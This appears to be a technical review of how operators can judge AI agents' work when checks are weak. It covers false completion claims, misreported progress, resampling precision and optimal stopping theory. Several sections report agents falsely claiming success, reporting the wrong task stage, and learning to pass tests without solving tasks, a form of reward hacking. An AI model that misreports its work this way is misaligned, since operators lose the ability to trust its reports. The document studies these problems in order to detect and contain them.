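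Advani studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it failed. The main data were 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench. Five models judged a sample of the runs. Advani scored each judge by the probability that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, whatever instructions it received. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification raised its score only from 0.576 to 0.632. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

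A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the transcripts contained signs of failure that the judges missed. But the classifier had learned those signs from runs labeled with the help of τ²-bench's external check, so building it required such a check. When Advani set it to flag a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms.

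A judge can also do well from a transcript alone. Park and Choi cite EvilGenie, a 2025 coding benchmark on which a model reading the transcript was highly effective at detecting reward hacking and hidden tests added little. The available evidence limits how accurate any judge can be, and the judge's quality determines how close it comes to that limit. An operator whose evidence of success is outside the transcript should give the judge access to it before looking for a stronger judge. If the transcript already contains that evidence, a better judge or a trained classifier may be enough.

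### Judging how much work remains

An agent can be right about every item it has produced and still be wrong about whether it has finished. Xie's agent, for example, reported 100% coverage of an archive when it had covered 15.9%. Xie calls this mistake "denominator blindness" and attributes it to having the same agent do the work and judge whether it is complete.

Xie's system, Forage, divides the two jobs. One agent estimates how many items exist and writes a script to measure coverage, while another writes the script that collects them. Neither can see the other's code. The agents found 98.8% of the items and judged their coverage accurately. The separation may not fully explain this result, because the evaluating agent also had better evidence: it had to base its estimate on outside sources such as site maps and archive indexes.

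That accuracy is harder to confirm when nobody knows the true total. In later experiments, Xie had agents list every NVIDIA desktop graphics card released from 1990 to 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated totals between 265 and 303 in different runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated between 320 and 411. Each run's coverage score is the share of its own estimated total that it listed, so two runs can both score 100% with lists of different lengths. When Sonnet received the notes that Opus had accumulated, three runs each estimated 266. Those runs had read the same notes, so their agreement is weak evidence that 266 is right, though Xie takes it as a sign of better calibration.

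Agents also misreport their progress on tasks with a definite end. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, changed the instructions in τ²-bench so that the agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag naming one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. To find the true stage, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. They could not separate the first two stages this way, so they accepted either tag before the agent had acted.

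On the telecom tasks, more than 90% of the reports from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct before they acted and 87–89% were correct after completion, but only 6–12% were correct while the work was under way. Most of the wrong mid-task reports named a stage that the agent had already passed. Among the five models that were least accurate mid-task, 10–18% of the wrong mid-task reports were premature claims of completion.

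Some newer models had the opposite problem. GPT-6 Astra named the right stage in every report during the work, but in only 48% of reports after the task was complete. These figures ignore a formatting wrapper that made all of GPT-6 Astra's tags invalid under the strict rules. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also much less accurate at the end than in the middle. Whenever these three models were wrong at the end, they named an earlier stage. Some of these errors may come from a different definition of completion. For example, the benchmark counts a transfer to a human agent as complete, while a model may not report completion until the customer's problem is solved.

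In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agents needed and told them another system would handle the unfinished step. The tasks were just as incomplete as before, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The agents may have been reporting that they had nothing left to do themselves.

An agent's report that it has finished matters when software uses it to end the run. In one test, agents that had to output a completion marker finished 13 percentage points fewer tasks than agents whose runs ended when they stopped calling tools. Only 1.6% of the marker runs ended because the agent claimed completion too early, while 22.7% ended because the marker was missing. The two groups had different instructions, so the stopping method may not explain the whole gap.

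### When completion claims are mostly right

On well-specified tasks, most completion claims are true. Of Advani's 9,876 customer-service runs, 8,146 succeeded and 616 ended in a false claim of success. If every successful run ended with a completion claim, about 93% of the claims were correct. Another 361 failed runs ended with an ambiguous message, and counting them as false claims lowers the figure to 89%. The telecom tasks had 3,608 successes and only 15 false claims.

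The same study reports that 45–48% of the failed runs in the airline and retail tasks ended in a claim of success. Most runs succeeded, so these false claims are a smaller share of all runs. A claim of success is less likely to be true on harder tasks. Suppose an agent claims success after every success and after 47% of its failures. If it succeeds 78% of the time, roughly the rate in those two domains, 88% of its claims are true. If it succeeds 27% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the overconfidence study, only 44% are true.

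The favorable results share two features besides a high success rate. Someone stated the success criteria in advance, and the checker had access to the evidence. Both were true of the SAT puzzles and the five-requirement web page. In the sign-up task, the checker lacked the evidence, and in the archive task, the total was unknown. A third feature may be that someone can contradict the agent. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the phone's state independently, and false claims made up only 3% of failures. Advani warns that telecom is a single domain and also differs from the others in other ways.

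Available evidence helps only if the agent checks it. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, false successes often came from runs in which the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing and then reported that it had finished. Models also differ in how often they falsely claim success when they fail. On τ²-bench, such claims made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. In those runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

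## Why more attempts do not cure a weak oracle

When an agent cannot judge its own work, the operator can run it on the same task several times and keep the first result that passes a check, such as a test suite. Researchers call this resampling. Extra attempts give the agent more chances to succeed, but if the check is a weak oracle, failed work can also pass on any of them.

### Precision on a single task

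Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds at a task, *s* the oracle's sensitivity, and *f* its false accept rate, the share of failed work that it accepts. In any one attempt, the chance that the agent succeeds and the oracle accepts the result is *ps*. The chance that the agent fails and the oracle accepts the result anyway is (1 − *p*)*f*. So

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

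Suppose an oracle has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false accept rate of 0.05. If the agent solves a task in 20% of attempts, precision is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%. If it solves a harder task in 1% of attempts, precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%. An accepted answer to the harder task is therefore probably wrong, even though the oracle rejects 95% of failed work.

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is good by *s*/*f*, which is 18 here. Odds of 1 to 4 become 4.5 to 1. On the harder task, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is a precision of 15%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift that precision to just 17%, while cutting the false accept rate to 0.5% would lift it to 65%.

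Retrying changes neither *p*, *s* nor *f*. If the attempts are independent, an answer that passes on the fortieth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a right answer after *N* attempts:

precision × (1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*), where *A* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

*A* is the chance that the oracle accepts any given attempt, so the part in parentheses is the chance that it accepts at least one of the *N*. As *N* grows, that chance approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches the precision. On the harder task, fifty attempts give a 95% chance of an accepted answer and a 15% chance of a correct one, and further attempts make almost no difference.

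### Precision over a mixture of tasks

Operators usually have tasks of varying difficulty and don't know which are harder. Suppose 500 tasks are like the easier one above and 500 are like the harder one, and the agent retries each task until the oracle accepts an answer or the attempts run out.

| Attempts allowed per task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
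| 1 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 5 | 311 | 175 | 64% |
| 10 | 410 | 275 | 60% |
| 20 | 460 | 387 | 54% |
| Unlimited | 486 | 514 | 49% |

Precision on each task stays the same, but the mix of accepted answers changes. The oracle accepts answers to most of the easier tasks early. After ten attempts, only 42 easier tasks still lack an accepted answer, compared with 274 harder ones, so most later acceptances come from tasks where passing the oracle is weak evidence that an answer is right. Going from 20 attempts to an unlimited number adds 26 right answers and 127 wrong ones.

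Problems in real workloads often vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar reports that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in 27% of attempts on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. They actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

An operator with many tasks can do better by moving on after a failure. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) proved in *More Bang for the Buck* that sending each unsolved task to the back of the queue after one attempt solves more tasks for the same budget than retrying each until it is solved. They extended the result to imperfect oracles whose false accept and false reject rates sum to less than 1. In the example above, 1,000 attempts on fresh tasks would yield about 95 right answers at 68% precision, while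 retrying each task until an answer passed would yield about 45 at 49% precision. This doesn't help an operator with only one program to examine, because the agent has no fresh tasks to move on to.

### When an accepted answer is not worth having

More attempts do produce more right answers, so whether they are worthwhile depends on what the wrong ones cost. Suppose a right answer brings a benefit *B*, a wrong one that the operator relies on costs *C*, and a rejected one is worth nothing. Relying on accepted answers pays only if precision × *B* is greater than (1 − precision) × *C*. It stops paying when

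*C*/*B* > precision / (1 − precision).

The limit is 4.5 for the easier task and 0.18 for the harder one. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the operator should use accepted answers to the easier task and discard those to the harder one.

An operator who can't tell the tasks apart has to set the same limit on attempts for all of them. In the equal mix, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the seventh attempt is the last that does more good than harm on average, even if computing is free. If a wrong answer does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a right one does good, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

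A proof checker avoids this problem because it has no false accepts (*f* = 0). Its precision is 100% however rarely the agent succeeds, so the operator can keep trying for as long as they can afford the computing. False rejects only make the search longer. A prover that succeeds in 1% of attempts, with a checker that accepts 90% of its valid proofs, would need about 111 attempts on average. The guarantee covers only the theorem as someone wrote it in the formal language, which may not be the theorem they meant.

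### Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan's experiments

By 2024, some researchers hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one by retrying until its code passed the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that false accepts limit how much this method can achieve. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python problems, with the original tests as the oracle. They then ran the passing programs on a much larger set of hidden tests, which served as the ground truth. Most models wrote 200 programs for each HumanEval problem, and every model wrote 50 for each MBPP problem.

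The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs failed the hidden tests. One HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted each number to an integer, which the original tests missed because their lists contained only integers. Unlimited attempts can raise accuracy only as far as precision, so several weak models could never match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems.

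Stroebl and colleagues next penalized wrong answers. A right program that passed the tests scored 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost up to 8 points, and a problem with no passing program scored 0. They ignored the cost of computing. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. Without a penalty there would be no such limit, because extra attempts can't reduce the number of right answers. Precision fell much more slowly for the Code Llama models, so they could make many more attempts when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

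The limits were low mainly because the benchmark mixed easy and hard problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the HumanEval problems were easy, and it solved them in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 13% for the rest. The original tests accepted about a quarter of its wrong programs. With these figures, the formula gives a precision of 96% on the easy problems and 37% on the hard ones. A simple model with two types of task, based on the same figures, put the best limit at three attempts or fewer when the harm from a wrong program was between 0.7 and 2 times the benefit of a right one.

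### Strong models make errors that are harder to catch

Iyengar reused these programs and reported what looks like the opposite result. On HumanEval, the false positive rate was 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. The two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities, although Iyengar presents the result as a replication. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong (1 minus precision), while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed (the false accept rate *f*).

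Both results can be true at once. A strong model makes fewer errors, but the ones it makes are more likely to pass the tests. As a hypothetical example, if the weak model succeeded in 10% of attempts and the strong one in 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, Iyengar's false accept rates would give a precision of 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The false accept rate depends on the model as well as the tests, so an operator who switches to a new model needs to measure it again.

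### Checking each answer more often

An operator can check each attempt several times instead of making more attempts. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges, comparing one randomly chosen judge's verdict with the majority of nine such verdicts. Repeated checks raise the precision ceiling only if they increase the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

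On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, majority voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, it added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, voting did not help. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 51% to 53%, and the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges voted to accept, so adding votes mostly repeated the mistake.

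Learned judges have the most difficulty with hard tasks. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested reward models, which are trained to score answers, on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in fewer than 30% of attempts. Bae set each model's threshold so that it accepted about 5% of wrong answers and allowed an average of two attempts per problem.

| Problems | Oracle | Problems solved | Problems with a wrong answer accepted |
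|---|---|---|---|
| 173 from MATH-500 | Perfect | 25.6% | 0% |
| | Qwen reward model | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| | InternLM2 reward model | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| 414 from GPQA | Perfect | 23.3% | 0% |
| | ArmorRM reward model | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| | Qwen reward model | 0.8% | 7.9% |

On the GPQA questions, ArmorRM accepted 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The ratio of these rates, *s*/*f*, was therefore about 1, so ArmorRM's approval gave no information about whether an answer was right.

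Bae also simulated oracle errors on hard problems, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem. A 20% false reject rate did little harm, but with a 5% false accept rate, the oracle accepted a wrong answer for most of the problems the model could never solve.

The same problem can arise in an open-ended search even within a single task. As an agent finds the easier vulnerabilities in a program, new ones become rarer and *p* falls. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery by AI, shows that if the false accept rate stays fixed, invalid results can come to make up most of what the system newly accepts. An operator who judges a long run by its first few findings will probably trust the later ones too much.

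### Does the result hold for current models?

The ceiling applies to any model whose attempts are independent, as long as the oracle accepts some failed work. Better models move the problem to harder tasks. An agent that succeeds in 95% of attempts has a precision of about 98% even if the oracle accepts 31% of its failed work, but it may still solve other tasks in only 1% of attempts. The size of the effect in the newest models is less certain because Iyengar's replication used programs from models available in 2024 and Bae's experiments do not cover frontier reasoning models.

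Attempts are also not always independent. An agent that reads the error messages from a failed attempt may do better on the next one, which raises *p*. It may also learn to satisfy the tests without solving the task, which raises *f*.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix 500 real issues from open-source software projects. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of these issues and reran the fixes of the 30 best agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the fixes that had passed before. The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. An earlier study, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that 7.8% of passing fixes from three systems were wrong. The higher rate in *SWE-ABS* may reflect more thorough testing rather than worse agents.

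Stronger tests can also reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that an inspection during the *SWE-ABS* work found 53 issues whose new tests were tied to details of the reference solution. The team revised or removed those tests before counting rejections, but the count still depends on the remaining tests being right. The original benchmark may have the same fault. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged issues whose tests seemed to demand more than the description asked for. The 30 best submissions resolved an average of 31% of the flagged issues and 88% of the others. That gap suggests the tests are partly to blame, though the flagged issues may also be harder for other reasons.

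These studies show that tests still accept a good deal of incorrect work from recent agents. But the studies graded submitted fixes and did not measure what happens when a current agent retries until its fix passes.

### What maintainers would merge

Tests can also be a weak oracle because they cover only part of what people want from the code. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgment of the software's maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, of which 265 had passed the tests. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

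Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the agents' test scores.

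Some of the changes that maintainers rejected did not fix the issue or broke other code, so they were false accepts even if the goal was only a working bug fix. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. These are false accepts only if the goal is code that the project can merge, which the tests were not designed to check. False rejects seemed rare. In a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, the maintainers would have accepted a fix for only one of 27 issues.

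The agents could not revise their single attempt, whereas human developers usually improve their changes in response to reviews. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompting could resolve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally have.

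In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* found a similar gap in a smaller study of 18 tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 changes, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and one also lacked part of the core functionality.

METR estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours over the tasks. The estimate is rough and based on very few cases, but it suggests that a wrongly accepted change can still save time if a reviewer catches the error and the repair is quick. If nobody reviews the change, the operator bears the full consequences of the error.

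## What optimal stopping theory says and what it assumes

An operator who caps the number of attempts in advance ignores what the agent learns during them. Optimal stopping theory studies how to use this information to decide when to stop. A stopping problem has a series of observations, a cost for each additional observation, and a payoff that depends on when the process ends. A stopping rule determines whether to continue, submit or give up, based on the observations so far.

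*Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) describes a simple case in which a language model follows a live sales call and decides at each point whether the salesperson should give up on the customer. Waiting takes the salesperson's time. The payoff is the profit if the sale goes through before the model quits, and zero if the model quits first. The company knows which past calls ended in a sale, so it can train and test the stopping rule on actual outcomes. An agent in an open-ended task often has no such record, and the classical models differ in the information they require instead.

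### Weitzman's search problem

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a problem in which Pandora faces several closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward. For each box, she knows how likely each possible reward is and the cost of opening it. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, and she keeps only the best reward she has found.

Suppose she already has a reward of *z* and is considering a box that costs *c* to open and contains *X*. If she stops, she keeps *z*. If she opens the box, she pays *c* and gains *X* − *z* when the new reward is larger, and nothing when it is not. The box's reservation value is the *z* at which the expected gain exactly covers the cost:

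*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)].

She should open the box only if she has less than *z* in hand. If opening it costs 5 and gives a 10% chance of finding 100, then 5 = 0.1 × (100 − *z*), so *z* = 50. With an unlimited supply of such boxes, the whole search is also worth 50, because she opens ten on average, at a total cost of 50, to find 100.

When the boxes differ, Pandora should open them in descending order of reservation value and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. The box worth most on its own may not come first. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies for the same job but will use only one. The first costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period,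 the first is worth 55.5 on its own and the second only 19.7. The company should still develop the second one first, because its reservation value, adjusted for the delay, is about 58, compared with about 56 for the first. If the second succeeds, the search ends, and if it fails, the company can still develop the first.

The rule compares rewards already found with a threshold, so Pandora has to know what each opened box contained. In Weitzman's model, opening a box reveals its contents. An agent with a weak oracle learns only whether the oracle accepted its work. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem by replacing the true reward with its expected value, given what the searcher can learn. The table applies this idea to the search that costs 5 and succeeds 10% of the time. It assumes that the check is free, a wrong answer is worth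 nothing, and attempts are unlimited.

| Check | Share of attempts accepted | Expected value of accepted work | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 10% | 100 | 50 |
| Accepts 90% of good work and 5% of failed work | 13.5% | 67 | 30 |
| Accepts 90% of good work and 20% of failed work | 27% | 33 | 15 |
| None | 100% | 10 | 5 |

Nine tenths of the value of this search comes from being able to recognize success. An agent that can't do so loses even more if wrong answers do harm. If each wrong answer subtracts 40, an answer that passes the check in the third row is worth about 7 on average but takes about 19 to obtain, so the search isn't worth starting.

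Pandora also knows the odds, which an agent usually does not. Her boxes are independent, so she learns nothing about the next box from a failure. After 30 failures in a row, she would still follow the rule and open another box with a 10% chance of 100. If the 10% is right, a run that long would happen only about 4% of the time, so a sensible searcher would begin to doubt the 10%. Weitzman listed the lack of any such learning among the model's unrealistic assumptions and warned that the rule "does not readily generalize".

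### Submitting work without checking it

In Weitzman's model, Pandora must open a box before she can take what is in it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2018) drops this requirement. In Doval's example, a student can attend a school's visit day before accepting a place, or accept without visiting. An agent with finished but unchecked work has much the same choice, and Doval's model is the closest classical match to submitting that work unchecked.

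Inspection is useful here because it can save the searcher from a bad box. Suppose the searcher has a fallback worth *b*, such as an older version of the work. If the box turns out to be worth less than *b*, inspecting it saves the difference. The backup value is the *b* at which the expected saving equals the cost of inspection:

*c* = E[max(*b* − *X*, 0)].

If a box has a 10% chance of holding 100 and is otherwise empty, and inspecting it costs 5, this gives 5 = 0.9 × *b*, so *b* is about 5.6. A searcher whose fallback is worth less than 5.6 should take the box without looking. She should inspect the box if her fallback is worth between 5.6 and 50, and keep the fallback if it is worth more than 50.

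An agent with no fallback should therefore submit this work unchecked, for an expected value of 10. Checking first would lower that to 5, because an agent that found a failure would still have nothing. If failed work does harm, with a value of −20, submitting unchecked has an expected value of −8 and the backup value falls to about −14. An agent that can choose not to submit, for a value of 0, should then check first. The reservation value is still 50, since it depends only on outcomes better than the fallback.

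With several boxes, the option to skip inspection can also change the best order in which to inspect them. Suppose Doval's student has places at two schools, and each visit costs 0.25. School A will turn out to be worth 1, 2 or 5 to him, and school B either 0 or 3. If he had to visit a school before accepting, he would start with A, because a 5 would end the search. When visits are optional, he should start with B, because if B is worth 0, he can accept A without visiting it. With a third school, the best order for A and B can depend on what he finds there, so no fixed ranking works.

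Fisch and colleagues note that finding the best policy for this version is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient on every large case. There are simple approximations, including one in *Local hedging for Pandora's box with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024) that is guaranteed to come within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum.

Inspection in Doval's model still reveals the truth. If an agent's check would give the same verdict on good and failed work, it cannot change the decision, so under the theory the agent should skip it. The agent should then submit the work if the work's expected value exceeds that of the fallback.

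### Wald's test and the report that never changes

Wald's sequential test is for choosing between two explanations when you learn only a little from each observation, whereas Pandora learns everything about a box from one look. Coleman's lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the test to a problem that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met as wartime analysts at Columbia University. Abraham Wald published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

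For an agent, the two explanations could be that its work is good and that it has failed. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the work is good, divided by its probability if the work has failed. The tester multiplies the ratios together as results arrive. Let α be the tolerable chance of accepting failed work and β the tolerable chance of rejecting good work. The tester stops and accepts the work when the product reaches

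(1 − β)/α,

and stops and rejects it when the product falls to

β/(1 − α).

If both error rates are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Suppose a noisy check passes good work 90% of the time and failed work 30% of the time. Each pass multiplies the product by 3, and each failure divides it by 7. Three passes in a row give 27, enough to accept, and two failures give 1/49, enough to reject. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

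The test works only if its observations are more likely under one explanation than the other and the tester knows by how much. In Park and Choi's web page experiment, the agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, whether or not sign-ups rose. The probability of that report was 1 in either case, so its likelihood ratio was 1. Each report therefore multiplies the running product by 1, and the test never reaches a threshold.

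Repeating a report adds little evidence, even when the report carries some information. If an agent claims success after every success and after 47% of its failures, one claim has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Four such claims would be enough to accept the work at the 5% level if they were independent, but claims from the same agent about the same run aren't. If the agent always repeats its first answer, every later claim has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. Rerunning a test suite on unchanged code also adds none, unless the results vary from run to run.

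*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) gives a practical example of an uninformative signal. Three models debated each question, and a judge model scored their agreement from 0 to 1 after every round. Morandi used 40 separate questions from each benchmark to estimate how the scores differed between useful and unhelpful agreement, then applied Wald's test with 5% error rates and a limit of eight rounds.

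On grade-school math problems, the debate stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds. It took 4.06 model calls per question and was 97% accurate, compared with 15 calls and 99% for a fixed five-round debate. Since the test nearly always stopped the debate after one round, a fixed limit of one round would have saved about as many calls. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the judge's scores were almost the same whether the models had agreed on a right answer or a wrong one. The debate hit the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions and took 2.1 times as many model calls as the fixed version, with about the same accuracy (94.2% compared with 93.8%).

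Morandi presents the second result as a useful warning, because an operator can see from the calibration questions that the score is uninformative. But an operator can run that calibration only on questions with known answers.

### When a search has found nothing

Long searches without a result are common in security work, and neither model covers what such a search has established. Testers who fuzz a program with generated inputs face the same problem. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the researcher running the fuzzer decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

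Böhme's answer came from ecology. Biologists who sample insects in a rain forest want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. For a fuzzer, each input is an insect, and the behavior it triggers, such as the path it takes through the program, is the species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will show a new behavior is

*f*₁/*n*,

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviors seen exactly once. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the estimate to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma machine.

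If each input shows one behavior, then *f*₁ of the *n* inputs show a behavior that no other input shows. Any of the *n* inputs could have come last, and the last one would have shown something new only if it was one of those *f*₁. If 20 behaviors have appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the chance that the next input shows something new is about 20 in a million.

An input that exposed an error for the first time would count as a new behavior. So if the fuzzer has found no errors, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, but not on the chance that the program contains one. If the chance of a new behavior stayed at 2 in 100,000 per input, another 50,000 inputs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

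Böhme's framework also estimates what further testing would achieve. If ten other behaviors have appeared exactly twice, it estimates that about 20 behaviors remain undiscovered. Another million inputs would find about 13 of them and lower the chance of a discovery on the next input to about 0.7 in 100,000. An operator can weigh that against the cost of running the fuzzer. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives a simpler example of a threshold, stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than 10 new branches of the program in 15 minutes.

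All of this depends on the fuzzer detecting the errors it triggers. Fuzzers can recognize a crash or, with the right tool, a buffer overflow. But if an input let an ordinary user gain administrator privileges, a fuzzer without a check for that would record no error. In *STADS* (2018), the longer paper that introduced the framework, Böhme therefore limits the guarantee to detectable vulnerabilities. A weak oracle can make the estimated risk look low because it misses errors that the search has already triggered.

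The estimate also assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. Many modern fuzzers are adaptive: they keep inputs that reach new code and generate variations on them. Böhme's first experiments, on six programs, suggested that the estimates were still reasonably accurate for one such fuzzer. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the original estimators substantially understate the risk, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as an adaptive fuzzer gets closer to it. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk level. The paper introduced new estimators that correct for this bias.

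Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found an error in the opposite direction. When the behaviors are pieces of code, one input can reveal hundreds of them, and the Good-Turing estimate counts each one separately. In their example, the hundredth input takes a long, rarely used path, which raises the number of pieces seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. The estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one piece seen exactly once, which gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03. On eight real programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who stopped at a chosen risk level would have wasted seven times as much time using Good-Turing as using their estimator.

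A language model agent looking for vulnerabilities is further from random sampling than either kind of fuzzer, because it reads the code, chooses its targets and changes its approach after each failure. It also makes far fewer attempts, and there is no obvious way to count the "species" among them. An agent could run a fuzzer and report the estimate for that part of its search, but the estimate would not cover the attacks it designed itself.

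### Stopping rules for language models

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 applied these stopping models to language models, mostly to reduce computation. A language model generally can't check whether its answer is right when deciding when to stop, so each method relies on another signal.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer a model generates as one of Weitzman's boxes. The reward is the score that a separate reward model gives the answer. Since nobody knows the distribution of scores in advance, the method starts with a high estimate of the reservation value, which keeps the search going, and lowers it as evidence accumulates. It also rescales the scores, because a good score on one prompt may be a poor one on another.

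On two sets of chat-assistant prompts, the method matched the average reward of generating a fixed number of answers and keeping the best, while generating 15–35% fewer answers. The reward model's score was used to measure both quality and savings, so the result does not show that the answers were right. If the reward model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, as one did with science answers in Bae's experiment, the method would only reach a high-scoring answer sooner, whether or not it was right.

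*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the agent an estimate of its chances and lets it reason about whether to check. The paper begins with a toy problem in which one box contains a prize and each look inside a box reduces the prize's value. If there are two boxes and a look leaves 90% of the value, looking first is worth 0.9, so the agent should guess without looking only if its guess is more than 90% likely to be right. A small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best policy when it was given the odds.

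On factual questions, the agent could answer from memory or look up a document at a cost. The signal was the model's stated confidence, which at first differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues used questions with known answers to correct it, reducing the gap to about 3 points. In a coding task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format, and a small predictor estimated the format from the file's name. In both tasks, agents that received the estimates balanced cost and success better than agents that did not, even when both had further training on the task. These gains depend on having past cases with known outcomes to estimate the chances from.

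*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a model to abandon an answer partway through its reasoning. At each step, a small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. The model stops when this estimate falls below the value of a fallback, such as passing the question to a person. Davidov and colleagues proved that this rule does at least as well as never stopping if the estimates are perfect.

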